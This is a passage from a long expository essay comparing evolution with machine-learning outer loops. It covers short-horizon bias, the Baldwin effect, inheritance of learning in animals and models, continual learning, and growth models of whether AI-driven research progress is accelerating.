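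On a simplified fitness landscape, where every step towards a better genome raised fitness, populations evolved close to the optimal mutation rate. When a wide valley of unfit genomes separated the peaks, the optimal rate rose but the evolved rate fell. This fall reinforced itself, because a lower rate meant a longer wait for a mutant to appear across the valley, which gave even lower rates more time to spread.

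To test whether waiting was the cause, the researchers ran contests between lineages with the optimal rate of 0.24 and others with a rate of 0.06. The optimal lineages won 149 of 250 contests. When one of their members started on the far side of the valley, they won 242.

The same mistake can occur in a training program. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied outer loops that choose the learning rate, the size of each step in gradient descent. A full training session for every outer step would take a great deal of computation, so researchers often judged a learning rate after about a hundred steps, although real training runs lasted many thousands.

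A two-parameter example shows why this favours small steps. The loss is ½x² + 0.005y², which is steep in x and shallow in y, and each training example adds random noise to the gradient in x. At the start, x fluctuates around its best value with a variance of 1/3, and y is 10 units from its best value.

| Learning rate | Average loss after 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 50 more steps at 0.05 |
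|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.014 |

The small learning rate looks better after ten steps because it reduces the fluctuations in x. But it hardly moves y, where most of the remaining improvement lies. The large rate brings y close to its best value, and a short final phase of small steps then removes the fluctuations.

In a similar problem with 1,000 dimensions, Wu and colleagues compared a schedule chosen for the best result at each step with one chosen for its result after 250 steps. The first ended with a loss of 63.86 and the second with 4.25. The team found the same bias in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Schedules chosen for their results after 100 steps cut the learning rate too quickly, and after 20,000 steps the training loss was over a thousand times higher than with a schedule chosen for that length. The bias disappeared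 in the simplified problem when they removed the noise or made all directions equally steep, but training a real network usually involves both noise and uneven slopes.

### Longer horizons for machines

A common way to save computation is to divide a long training run into short segments and adjust the learning rule after each one. The outer loop then misses any effect of an adjustment that appears only in later segments. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) describes a method that corrects for this. The method makes small random changes to several copies of the learning rule and scores each copy after every segment. It attributes each score to all the changes that copy has received since the run began, so it counts the later effects of early changes.

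Second-order selection gives similar credit in an asexual lineage, but a lineage that falls behind may die out before the success occurs. The program runs every copy to the end, however badly it performs.

Celo2 used this method. Its longest practice runs were 2,000 steps, but the optimiser still worked well when Moudgil and colleagues used it for 50,000 steps on a much larger image model. It reached the final loss of VeLO, an earlier learned optimiser, in about half as many steps, although VeLO's developers had used far more computation and practice runs of up to 200,000 steps. However, people still choose Celo2's learning rate and how it declines during training, so the outer loop does not control the settings that Wu and colleagues had found most vulnerable to short-horizon bias.

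Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue that practice still concentrates too much on early training, because every run starts from a new random network. Their method saves the state with the lowest loss in a run and starts most later runs from such a state. This alone made practice unstable, so they also had the optimiser imitate a standard one at first, then gradually phased this out. With a simple learned optimiser, accuracy on a large image-recognition test rose from 32 to 75 per cent. The gain for Celo2 was much smaller, from 75.9 to 76.4 per cent. Muon, a standard optimiser, still did better on the largest language model they tried. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well across model sizes than the best hand-designed ones.

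### How often the environment changes and returns

An environment that never changes gives a lineage no occasion to benefit from evolvability. Suppose a trait reduces fitness by c in every generation but saves its lineage L generations of adapting after each change, and each generation saved is worth b. If changes come every T generations, the trait pays for itself when

c × T < b × L

With a disadvantage of 0.1 per cent, an advantage of 10 per cent and 20 generations saved, the environment must change at least once every 2,000 generations. If the disadvantage is ten times larger, it must change at least once every 200 generations. Very rapid change doesn't help either, because conditions shift again before the lineage has adapted.

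Simulations support the idea that the best way to vary depends on how fast the environment changes. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's work on simulated proteins that could change by single mutations or by swapping larger pieces. Selection favoured the larger changes when the environment shifted faster or further. In Clune and colleagues' simplified world, the optimal mutation rate had its greatest advantage over other rates when the environment switched about every 300 generations.

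The number of generations saved also depends on whether old conditions return. Metapopulation B and the programs in Kumawat and colleagues' study both evolved ways to return quickly to a former state, but this saves no generations if that state is never useful again. A high mutation rate can still help in that case.

Engineers can choose how often tasks change and return. MAML can sample new tasks at every outer step, while Celo2 was trained on the same four image datasets throughout. Engineers can test adaptation to cold without waiting for an ice age, but only if they think to include cold among the tasks.

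### Differences of degree and differences of kind

The loops' clock times differ in degree, even though 25 years is about five billion times as long as 0.16 seconds. Bacteria and elephants also differ greatly in generation time, but both evolve by natural selection. The number of inner steps per outer step also differs in degree, and it varies as much among machines as between machines and animals.

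Gradient-based meta-learning gets a different kind of information from each outer step than evolution does. A gradient indicates how to change every weight, whereas survival only determines which genomes continue. But not all meta-learning differs from evolution in this way, since Celo2's outer loop also learned only from the scores of randomly altered copies.

The clearest difference in kind is control over the horizon, the time allowed before a change is judged. An engineer can postpone judgement, restart from a saved state or give early changes credit for late results, whereas natural selection cannot keep a losing lineage alive on the chance that it will do well later. Barnett and colleagues gave their bacteria a longer horizon in much the same way as an engineer would, by judging each lineage on whether it could make the next switch.

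Using this control takes a lot of compute, however, so developers of the largest models cannot try every training recipe at full length. They test many of them on smaller and shorter runs. A recipe that learns quickly at first may be chosen over one that would have learned more in a full-length run, just as the programs that never mutated won in Avida.

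## Whether what is learned in a lifetime is passed on

Full-length tests of a training recipe take a lot of computation, partly because each run usually starts from random weights and the network must learn everything again. Engineers can avoid this by starting from a saved network. This is not possible in evolution, because offspring don't inherit a trained brain. Whether learning is inherited therefore looks like the clearest difference between the two outer loops of the lifetime comparison.

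### Why learning does not reach the genes

In mammals and many other animals, the cells that will become eggs and sperm (the germ line) separate from the rest of the body early in development. Learning changes connections in the brain, and biologists know of no mechanism that rewrites the DNA in eggs or sperm to match. Such a mechanism would let offspring inherit what a parent learned, a form of Lamarckian inheritance.

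*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes a second obstacle, which would remain even if brain cells could send messages to the germ line. Genes affect the brain through development, so passing on a skill would require working backwards through a very complicated process to find the genetic changes that would produce a brain with that skill. There may also be no genome that would produce it, because the brain has far more connections than genes can specify one by one. Neural networks avoid this problem whenever training changes the same numbers that the next network inherits.

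### The indirect route

Learning can still influence evolution by changing which genes selection favours, even though no learned information enters the genes. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896, as did others. When selection favours learning a valuable skill faster, animals born with part of the skill have an advantage, so the genes for that part spread. After many generations, animals may be born with the whole skill.

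Hinton and Nowlan built an extreme example in which an organism has a network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of all 20 benefits it. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 sets the connection correctly, a 0 sets it wrongly, and a ? leaves it to learning. The organism learns by trying random settings for its ? connections until it finds the right arrangement or runs out of trials.

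Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the details. The population has 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 trials. At the start, half the genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. An organism that succeeds on trial i has a fitness of

F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i)/1000

An organism born with the right arrangement scores 20, and one that never finds it scores 1.

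Without learning, there are 2²⁰ arrangements, or about a million, and having 19 connections right is worth no more than having none right. With learning, any organism without a 0 has a chance. Only about three founders in 1,000 qualify (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003), but that is enough to start with. Harvey calculated the expected fitness of organisms whose other genes are all correct:

| Connections left to learning | Expected fitness |
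|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 13 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 15.23 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 20.00 |

Learning turns an isolated fitness peak into a slope. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of the right genes, which would otherwise be useless. In Harvey's reruns, very fit organisms typically appeared between generations 5 and 15, after at most about 15,000 organisms had lived. Hinton and Nowlan's simulations without learning never solved the problem.

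The slope is almost flat in the bottom rows of the table. An organism with five connections left to learn does almost as well as one born with everything right, so selection hardly favours replacing the last few ?s. In 20 runs of 500 generations, Harvey found that between 6 and 20 per cent of genes were still ?. In 19 of the runs, at least one connection was ? in every organism, so the population could no longer make the whole arrangement innate without new mutations. The first successful organism's genes spread so fast that its ?s spread with them, and chance then fixed some of those ?s in the population.

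Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the 1987 simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, not that learned behaviour becomes innate. They ran the model until all the organisms were identical. With learning, the fully innate arrangement took over in 16.7 per cent of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimate that without learning it would take over in about one run in 11 million. The Baldwin effect does occur in this model, but most populations never reach the fully innate arrangement.

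The fully innate arrangement was most likely to take over when organisms had about 256 (2⁸) learning trials. It was less likely to do so with 1,000, because good learners gain little from better genes. When Fontanari and Santos let the number of trials evolve, selection did not settle on the best value.

The example also assumes that evolution cannot reach the trait through small improvements that are each useful. Hinton and Nowlan concede that the effect is of little interest to biologists who think most traits can evolve this way. An eye that works slightly better is already useful, for instance, so its evolution may not need help from learning.

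### Evolving networks that learn faster

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) tested this route with networks that learn by gradient descent. In each generation they trained every network briefly, scored the results and chose the best as parents. Each offspring received a mutated copy of the weights its parent had before training, so learning affected only which networks reproduced.

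In one task, networks learned the attributes of various plants and animals. A network that had not evolved needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, and one from a line that had evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Before this training, however, the evolved networks were no better at the task than their ancestors, so their weights, like MAML's starting point, were useful only for learning.

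eLife, which published the paper with its reviews, calls the evidence incomplete. The first reviewer asks for a control to show how much selection contributed, and points out that the networks evolved for a single problem, whereas animals have to learn many. The second disputes the novelty. Hinton and Nowlan's earlier organisms also inherited only their starting state, and Fernando and colleagues had evolved the starting weights of deep networks in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018). In 2020 Song and colleagues published a version of MAML with an evolutionary outer loop.

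The second reviewer also suspects that the speed-up may have come from evolution making the network's internal responses to each plant and animal more distinct, which would make any labels easier to learn later. If so, the networks became better prepared for these particular items, not better at learning in general. A test on new items could show which of these happened.

The process also required a lot of training. If the population stayed at 100 networks, with 100 training passes each, 4,000 generations took 40 million passes. Each later network saves about 1,450 passes, so there is a net saving only after about 28,000 networks have used the result. A species can make up for such a long process because every newborn benefits.

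### Leaks in the biological barrier

Organisms do pass on some of the changes they acquire during their lives. Cells attach chemical marks to DNA and to the proteins that package it, and these epigenetic marks affect which genes a cell uses without changing the genes themselves. Diet, stress and other conditions can alter the marks.

Mammals erase most of the chemical marks on their DNA twice, once as eggs and sperm develop and again in the early embryo. *Non-genomic transmission of longevity between generations* cites a study of human germ cells in which 7.8 per cent of one type of mark remained in males and 6.0 per cent in females when the fewest were left. Some stretches of DNA regularly escape erasure, but many of their marks may have nothing to do with what happened to the parent. If survival were random instead, at 7 per cent per generation, only about one mark in 3,000 would be left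 after three generations.

Other effects are easily mistaken for this kind of inheritance. When a pregnant animal is exposed to a toxin, so are her fetus and its germ cells, which will produce her grandchildren. *The social construction of the social epigenome and the larger biological context* therefore looks for evidence in great-grandchildren and later generations, and finds it lacking in humans and rare in other mammals. *Paternal diet induces transgenerational epigenetic inheritance of DNA methylation signatures and phenotypes* reports such inheritance in sheep, while Whitelaw (2015), in *Disputing Lamarckian epigenetic inheritance in mammals*, discusses a study in which changes caused by chemicals in the womb did not persist.

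The barrier is weaker in some other organisms. Plants form their germ line late in life from ordinary body cells, as *Non-genetic inheritance via the male germline in mammals* explains, and they erase fewer epigenetic marks. *Epigenetic regulation in early embryogenesis* describes roundworms that use RNA to pass on resistance to a pathogen. Bacteria have no separate germ line. Many cut short pieces from the DNA of invading viruses and store them in their own genome, which helps their descendants recognise the same viruses. This is close to literal inheritance of experience, but the cell can store only one kind of information this way.

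| Channel | What it carries | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Epigenetic marks in mammals | Settings for a small share of genes | Rarely beyond the generations directly exposed |
| Epigenetic marks in plants and worms | Settings for more genes, including some defences | Often several generations |
| Symbionts, such as bacteria that protect aphids from parasitic wasps | A whole microbe with all its genes | As long as mothers keep passing it on |
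| Virus fragments stored by bacteria | About 30 DNA letters each, or 60 bits | Until the lineage loses the fragment |
| Genes that bacteria take from other lineages | Usually one or a few working genes | Indefinitely if they stay useful |
| Teaching and imitation | Skills and, in humans, any knowledge people can express | As long as each generation learns it again |

Most of what a brain learns can be passed on only through teaching and imitation. Pope's explanation of the human jump depends on them, and other ways of passing on learning add little to it. Even culture doesn't transmit a brain's state directly, so a violinist's pupil who gets instructions and demonstrations still has to practise for years.

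### What one model hands to the next

Developers have several ways to pass learning from one model to another, and most of them also lose something.

| What passes | How the successor gets it | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers copy the numbers | Nothing, if the design stays the same |
| Outputs, through distillation | The successor trains to match an older model's answers or probabilities | Whatever the chosen questions do not bring out |
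| Synthetic data | The successor trains on text that an older model wrote | Knowledge that the text leaves out |
| Code and notes | The successor runs or reads them | Skills that the older model could not write down |
| A learned learning rule | New agents train by the rule | What earlier agents learned about particular tasks |

Copying a model's weights has no biological counterpart. It is also easy, since a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up only 14 gigabytes. Distillation and synthetic data are more like teaching, because the new model learns from the earlier model's outputs rather than its weights. Learning rules that were themselves learned, such as DiscoRL's, resemble genes for learning, since each new agent still has to learn its own task.

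Copied weights fit only a network with the same structure, unless developers find a way to convert them. Simulated robots have the same problem when their bodies evolve. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026), each robot had one network that controlled its movements and another that evaluated them. Offspring could inherit the controller because it applied one small network to every segment of the body. The evaluating network depended on the shape of the whole body, so each offspring had to train its own from scratch.

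Developers designing a new large model can continue training an old one, which preserves its weights but also its design, or start from random weights and pass on only data, code and recipes.

### Continual learning in late 2026

Continual learning means learning from a sequence of tasks or changing data without losing earlier abilities. Deployed language models mostly do not update their weights in this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, so telling the model in a chat that it did well does not change them. Freezing the weights protects the model from users who would teach it to be racist. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) observe in *Position* that agents trained by reward also typically stop learning once deployed, even when information about their success keeps arriving, as it does for coding assistants.

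Most practical progress has come from storing an agent's lessons outside the model's weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts both this and changing the weights as continual learning. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), for example, a coding agent writes down a skill after receiving feedback on a repair, then retrieves the note when a similar bug appears. *When Memories Get Good* compares such notes to the summaries that models write when a session gets too long for their context window. In both cases, one instance of a model writes instructions for a later one.

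The gains can be large. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent stored which attempts had succeeded and the corrections it received afterwards. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only search a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed. But *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that researchers had mostly demonstrated such gains on benchmarks with a single, unchanging kind of task. A note that helps with one kind of task may mislead the agent on another.

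A model's weights can also be updated during use. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that trains a model in the background on its own recent experience while users continue to talk to it. On an adversarial task, the updated model did better in later situations and forgot less than a model that kept its experience in context. Reusing stored experience several times was important because an agent in the real world cannot rewind a situation and try again. These results are promising but come from a single task, and developers of the largest models have not widely adopted such updates because simple versions often damage existing abilities.

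What a model learns in use can still reach its successors, but more slowly. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a cycle for robots in which developers identify a weakness, collect experience that addresses it, train a new version offline, and release that version only after it passes tests of new skills, old skills and safety. This cycle passes on only the learning that developers select, and only as fast as they repeat it.

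### When inheriting what was learned does harm

Simulations show that offspring often benefit from inheriting what their parents learned. *Lamarck's Revenge* (Eiben, 2023) reports that simulated robots with inherited controllers were fitter at birth because those controllers already suited their bodies.

However, the choice of comparison can exaggerate this benefit. Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, simulated creatures that gather food, divide and pass on some of their learned preferences. These populations took an average of 2,290 rounds to fill their world. In two comparisons, offspring instead inherited random changes of the same size. When the changes could affect preferences in any situation, including ones that never arose, at most 2 of 20 populations filled their world within 20,000 rounds. When the changes were limited to situations in which the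 parent had learned something, 18 of 20 did, and the average was 7,160 rounds with failures counted as 20,000. Inheriting learned preferences still helped, but much less than the first comparison implied.

De Bruin and colleagues found that inheriting learned behaviour did harm in their experiments only when new conditions called for the opposite behaviour and the robots could not detect the change. They evolved populations of 100 soft robots over 100 generations and compared offspring that inherited their parent's learned controller with offspring that inherited only its starting weights. On rough ground, inheriting the learned controller helped even when the terrain changed completely between generations, because walking on one rough surface is good preparation for another. When the robots had to move right in one generation and left in the next, it made them perform worse. Adding a sensor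 that indicated the right direction reversed this result, since a robot could then inherit one controller that worked both ways.

Passing on solutions can also narrow a search. Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, evolved solutions to two puzzles about networks of linked points. In the Lamarckian version, a short search improved each candidate, and its offspring inherited the improvements. In the Baldwinian version, the improvements counted towards the candidate's score, but its offspring did not inherit them. When the puzzle was to find as many points as possible with no links between them, the Baldwinian version did better on five of six sets of networks. On one set it found 42.1 points on average, compared with 37.8 for the Lamarckian version and 30.7 without any improvement step. On the other puzzle the two versions were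 almost equal. The Lamarckian version may have done worse on the first puzzle because, as earlier studies suggest, Lamarckian search tends to settle faster but is more likely to get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best.

Large networks that keep their learning face additional costs:

- **Forgetting.** By the simple model of culture used earlier, if each round of training destroys 5 per cent of what the network knew, the inherited stock levels off at 19 rounds' worth.
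- **Loss of plasticity.** A network trained on one task after another can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones. One cause is that some units stop responding to any input, so gradient descent no longer changes them. Starting again from random weights restores the ability, much as each newborn animal has a fresh brain.
- **Inherited errors.** Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that developers can delete a harmful document from a model's library, but have no reliable way to remove a harmful lesson from its weights. Every copy then has the same fault.
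- **Weaker selection for learning.** If offspring start with the answers, slow learners do nearly as well as fast ones, and an outer loop that scores only performance has less reason to keep the fast ones. The cost appears when the answers stop working.

The Baldwin effect can also replace a flexible skill with a fixed one, so this last drawback is not unique to Lamarckian inheritance. Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, stresses that learning has drawbacks as well as benefits, so selection may favour less of it once conditions become predictable.

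Animals and machines therefore differ less in whether they inherit learning than in which channels carry it and how much each channel loses. Human culture passes on a great deal despite the barrier around the germ line, and a model trained from scratch may inherit less directly than a child does from a teacher. The closest thing to a difference in kind is that a trained model can be copied exactly. But the copy preserves only what is already in the weights, which for most deployed models still excludes what they learned from their users the day before.

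## Which differences change the pace of improvement

Exact copies, quick tests and well-informed proposals can all make machines improve faster than lineages do. Whether they also make improvement accelerate is a separate question. To answer it, it helps to split the rate of improvement into four factors:

rate = trials per unit time × share that help × average gain × share retained

An outer loop tried 99 rewrites of the code of AIDE², the research agent, in eight days, or 12.4 a day. Seven per cent of them helped, each raising the agent's grade by 0.0107 on average, and the agent kept every gain, so the fraction kept was 1. Multiplying the formula's four factors gives an improvement of about 0.009 a day.

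| Difference between machines and lineages | Factor it mainly affects | Can a better system raise the factor further? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a variant can take hours instead of a generation | Trials per unit time | Yes, if the system speeds up its own tests |
| Gradients and language models propose changes, while mutation is blind | Share that help | Yes, but the share cannot exceed 1 |
| Engineers can write an objective that rewards learning well | Average gain in later rounds | Yes, if the system also improves the objective |
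| Engineers can decide how long to wait before judging a change | Average lasting gain | Only if it frees enough compute for longer tests |
| Developers can copy trained weights exactly | Share retained | No, once nearly everything is retained |

A change that raises one factor can lower another. Longer tests, for example, leave time for fewer trials.

Two of the factors are proportions, so neither can exceed 1. Perfect inheritance is therefore a large but one-time advantage. In the earlier model of culture, a species that lost nothing still added only one generation's worth of learning per generation, so it improved at a steady rate. Improvement can keep accelerating only if the number of trials or the size of the gains keeps growing.

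### Faster growth and accelerating growth

A simple growth model shows the difference. Let A be a system's ability, and suppose that

dA/dt = cA^β

Here c sets the overall speed and β describes how strongly present ability affects further improvement. This is an illustration, since nobody has shown that animals or machines follow such a simple rule. The table starts from A = 1 with c = 1 per year.

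| β | Ability after 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9.5 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.80 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.69 | 22,026 |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 400 | No value, because A becomes infinite after 2 years |

Raising c a hundredfold would fit ten years of progress into five weeks without changing the shapes of the curves. The percentage growth rate would still fall at β = 0.5 and stay constant at β = 1.

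Above 1, the growth rate itself rises. For β = 1.5, rearranging the equation and adding up the small changes gives

2/√A₀ − 2/√A = ct

where A₀ is the starting ability. As A grows without limit, the second term vanishes, so the model reaches infinity at t = 2/(c√A₀). Each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and an endless series of such doublings fits into a finite time. No real system can do this, so the result means only that progress would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

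Changing the units of A does not always change whether β is above or below 1. If A were replaced by its square, for example, a β of 1.5 would become 1.25 and a β of 0.5 would become 0.75. A logarithmic scale can change the result, because exponential growth looks like a straight line on it.

The four factors enter the model through their dependence on A. Suppose the number of trials grows as A^0.3, the share of trials that help as A^0.2, and the gain from each success as A^0.4, so that successes become smaller relative to what the system can already do. Multiplying the factors adds their exponents, so β is 0.9 and growth is slightly slower than exponential. A difference between machines and lineages contributes to acceleration only if it affects these exponents, which describe how gains in ability feed back into the factors.

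### Bacteria that improve ever more slowly

The bacteria that Woods and colleagues revived came from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each population to fresh broth that contains little sugar, and they keep the conditions the same. They can thaw frozen ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants to measure fitness.

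Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, analysed 50,000 generations of these measurements. They compared a curve that levels off at a ceiling with a power law, which keeps rising but ever more slowly:

w = (1 + bt)^a

In this formula, w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The power law fitted better than the other curve. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted later fitness well, while the other curve predicted too little improvement. In a 2015 follow-up, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues added another 10,000 generations, and the power law still fitted better.

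With a at about 0.095 and b at about 0.005, fitness rises by 45 per cent in the first 10,000 generations. Over the next 40,000, it rises only from 1.45 to 1.69. If the curve continued for 2.5 billion generations, or about a million years of daily transfers, fitness would reach about 4.7.

The power law is a case of the growth model. Differentiating it gives

dw/dt = ab · w^(1 − 1/a)

so β is 1 − 1/0.095, or about −9.5, the value in the first row of the growth table. Greater fitness makes further improvement much slower.

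Wiser and colleagues attribute the slowdown to two processes. A useful mutation tends to help less in a genome that is already fit. Asexual bacteria also cannot combine useful mutations from different lineages, so these mutations compete and a smaller share is retained. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) later disrupted genes throughout the genome in bacteria from different stages of the experiment. They found that the share of harmful mutations had changed little, but highly beneficial ones had become much rarer.

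Some of the populations evolved far higher mutation rates. They gained fitness somewhat faster than the others, but their gains still slowed, as one would expect from a change that raises c and leaves β unchanged.

A lineage can get better at producing useful variants, as Barnett's bacteria did, but in a constant environment this improvement was evidently too weak to offset the shrinking supply of large gains. Cumulative improvement therefore does not accelerate automatically, though progress could still be faster where new opportunities keep appearing.

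### Changing goals and hard problems

In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) compared how many generations a random population needed to reach a goal when the goal stayed fixed and when it kept changing. Evolution sped up most when the changing goals shared sub-problems, as they did in the work of Parter and colleagues. Populations tended to get stuck on local peaks under a fixed goal, and each change of goal moved them off these peaks.

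Varying the goals sped up progress by a larger factor on harder problems. Suppose, as an illustration, that a problem needing T generations under a fixed goal needs only √T under changing goals. A problem that took 10,000 generations would then take 100, and one that took a million would take 1,000. If the growing difficulty the bacteria face could be reduced in the same way, β would rise from −9.5 to −4.75.

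Reducing the difficulty to its square root would be a great improvement, but growth would still slow down, because the square root of a rising number also rises. Changing goals can therefore offset part of the increase in difficulty without accelerating growth. The researchers also had to supply the changing goals, and a population that had solved one family of problems did not generate a harder one.

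### How fast AI is improving

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, or grew a little over threefold a year.

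Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, which does not count as accelerating under the definition used here. The doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6, which is an acceleration, but the drop could have happened in a single step. If β were above 1, the doubling time would keep shrinking.

AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and the change came around April 2024, roughly when developers began training models to reason at length. Another Epoch AI analysis found an acceleration in three of four measures of ability. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Recent training may have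 concentrated on other kinds of task, so part of the acceleration may be limited to the tasks developers chose to train models on.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it to reason or follow instructions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this loss on the company's own code, for models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to this record. The logarithm of perplexity, which is equivalent to the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in six months of 2026 than in the previous three years. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as compute and data grow, would suggest a slowdown instead.

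The cause of a sharp bend is not clear from the curve alone, though. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The company also had unused room to increase compute. On this account, the line is steep because delayed progress arrived together, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone.

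The measurement also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that a change in how models split text into tokens may have distorted earlier scores. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could affect the ratio of 7.1 but could not by itself explain a fall in 2026. On this measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, although it was far more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A lab's progress could therefore speed up greatly with no change in its loss, or its loss could fall faster while its finished models improved at the usual rate.

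### Progress from AI and progress from more resources

AI companies have been adding staff and chips very quickly, so rapid progress could come from growing resources without any feedback from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations by asking what would happen to algorithmic efficiency if staff and compute stopped growing. It defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given ability. The paper calls acceleration self-sustaining if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the rate of new improvement by more than 1 per cent, which is equivalent to β exceeding 1.

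In their rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Suppose the rate of improvement depends on the square root of effort and the square root of existing efficiency. Efficiency then keeps tripling each year as long as effort does, and progress looks exponential. If effort stopped growing, efficiency would reach 2.4 times its starting level after one year instead of 3 times, and 14 times after five years instead of 243. A constant doubling time is therefore compatible with a β of only 0.5. In most industries that economists have studied, β without AI's help is well below 1.

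AI adds another loop, in which better algorithms produce better models, which help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength in three steps. A 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent, so 0.065 points raise it by about 0.6 per cent. In the long run, this gain adds another 0.6 per cent to efficiency.

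An initial gain of 1 per cent thus leads to further gains of about 0.6 per cent, then 0.35, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. The loop amplifies progress but dies out, as Yudkowsky's reinvested gains do when each is smaller than the last. It would sustain itself only if each ECI point raised research productivity by about 15 per cent. The researchers stress how uncertain the 9 per cent figure is, and they think it has been rising.

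Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

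The doubling is less certain than the headline suggests. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how the team separated AI's contribution from other causes.

A competing explanation starts from the public ECI scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's trend was close to a straight line before and after the change. The later doubling might therefore be the benefit of training models to reason, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. If so, c would have risen at the two companies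 at different times.

METR's team accepts that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025, but claims that AI explains most of why progress is still fast now. That claim can be tested by whether progress keeps speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, converts METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. It also considers a scenario in which the figure had been 1.2 in May. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months would be hard to explain by a single improvement in training. However, the evidence for it would be two uncertain estimates for one company, and the public scores so far fit nostalgebraist's straight line about as well.

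Training compute seems to explain less of the recent progress than many people assumed. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

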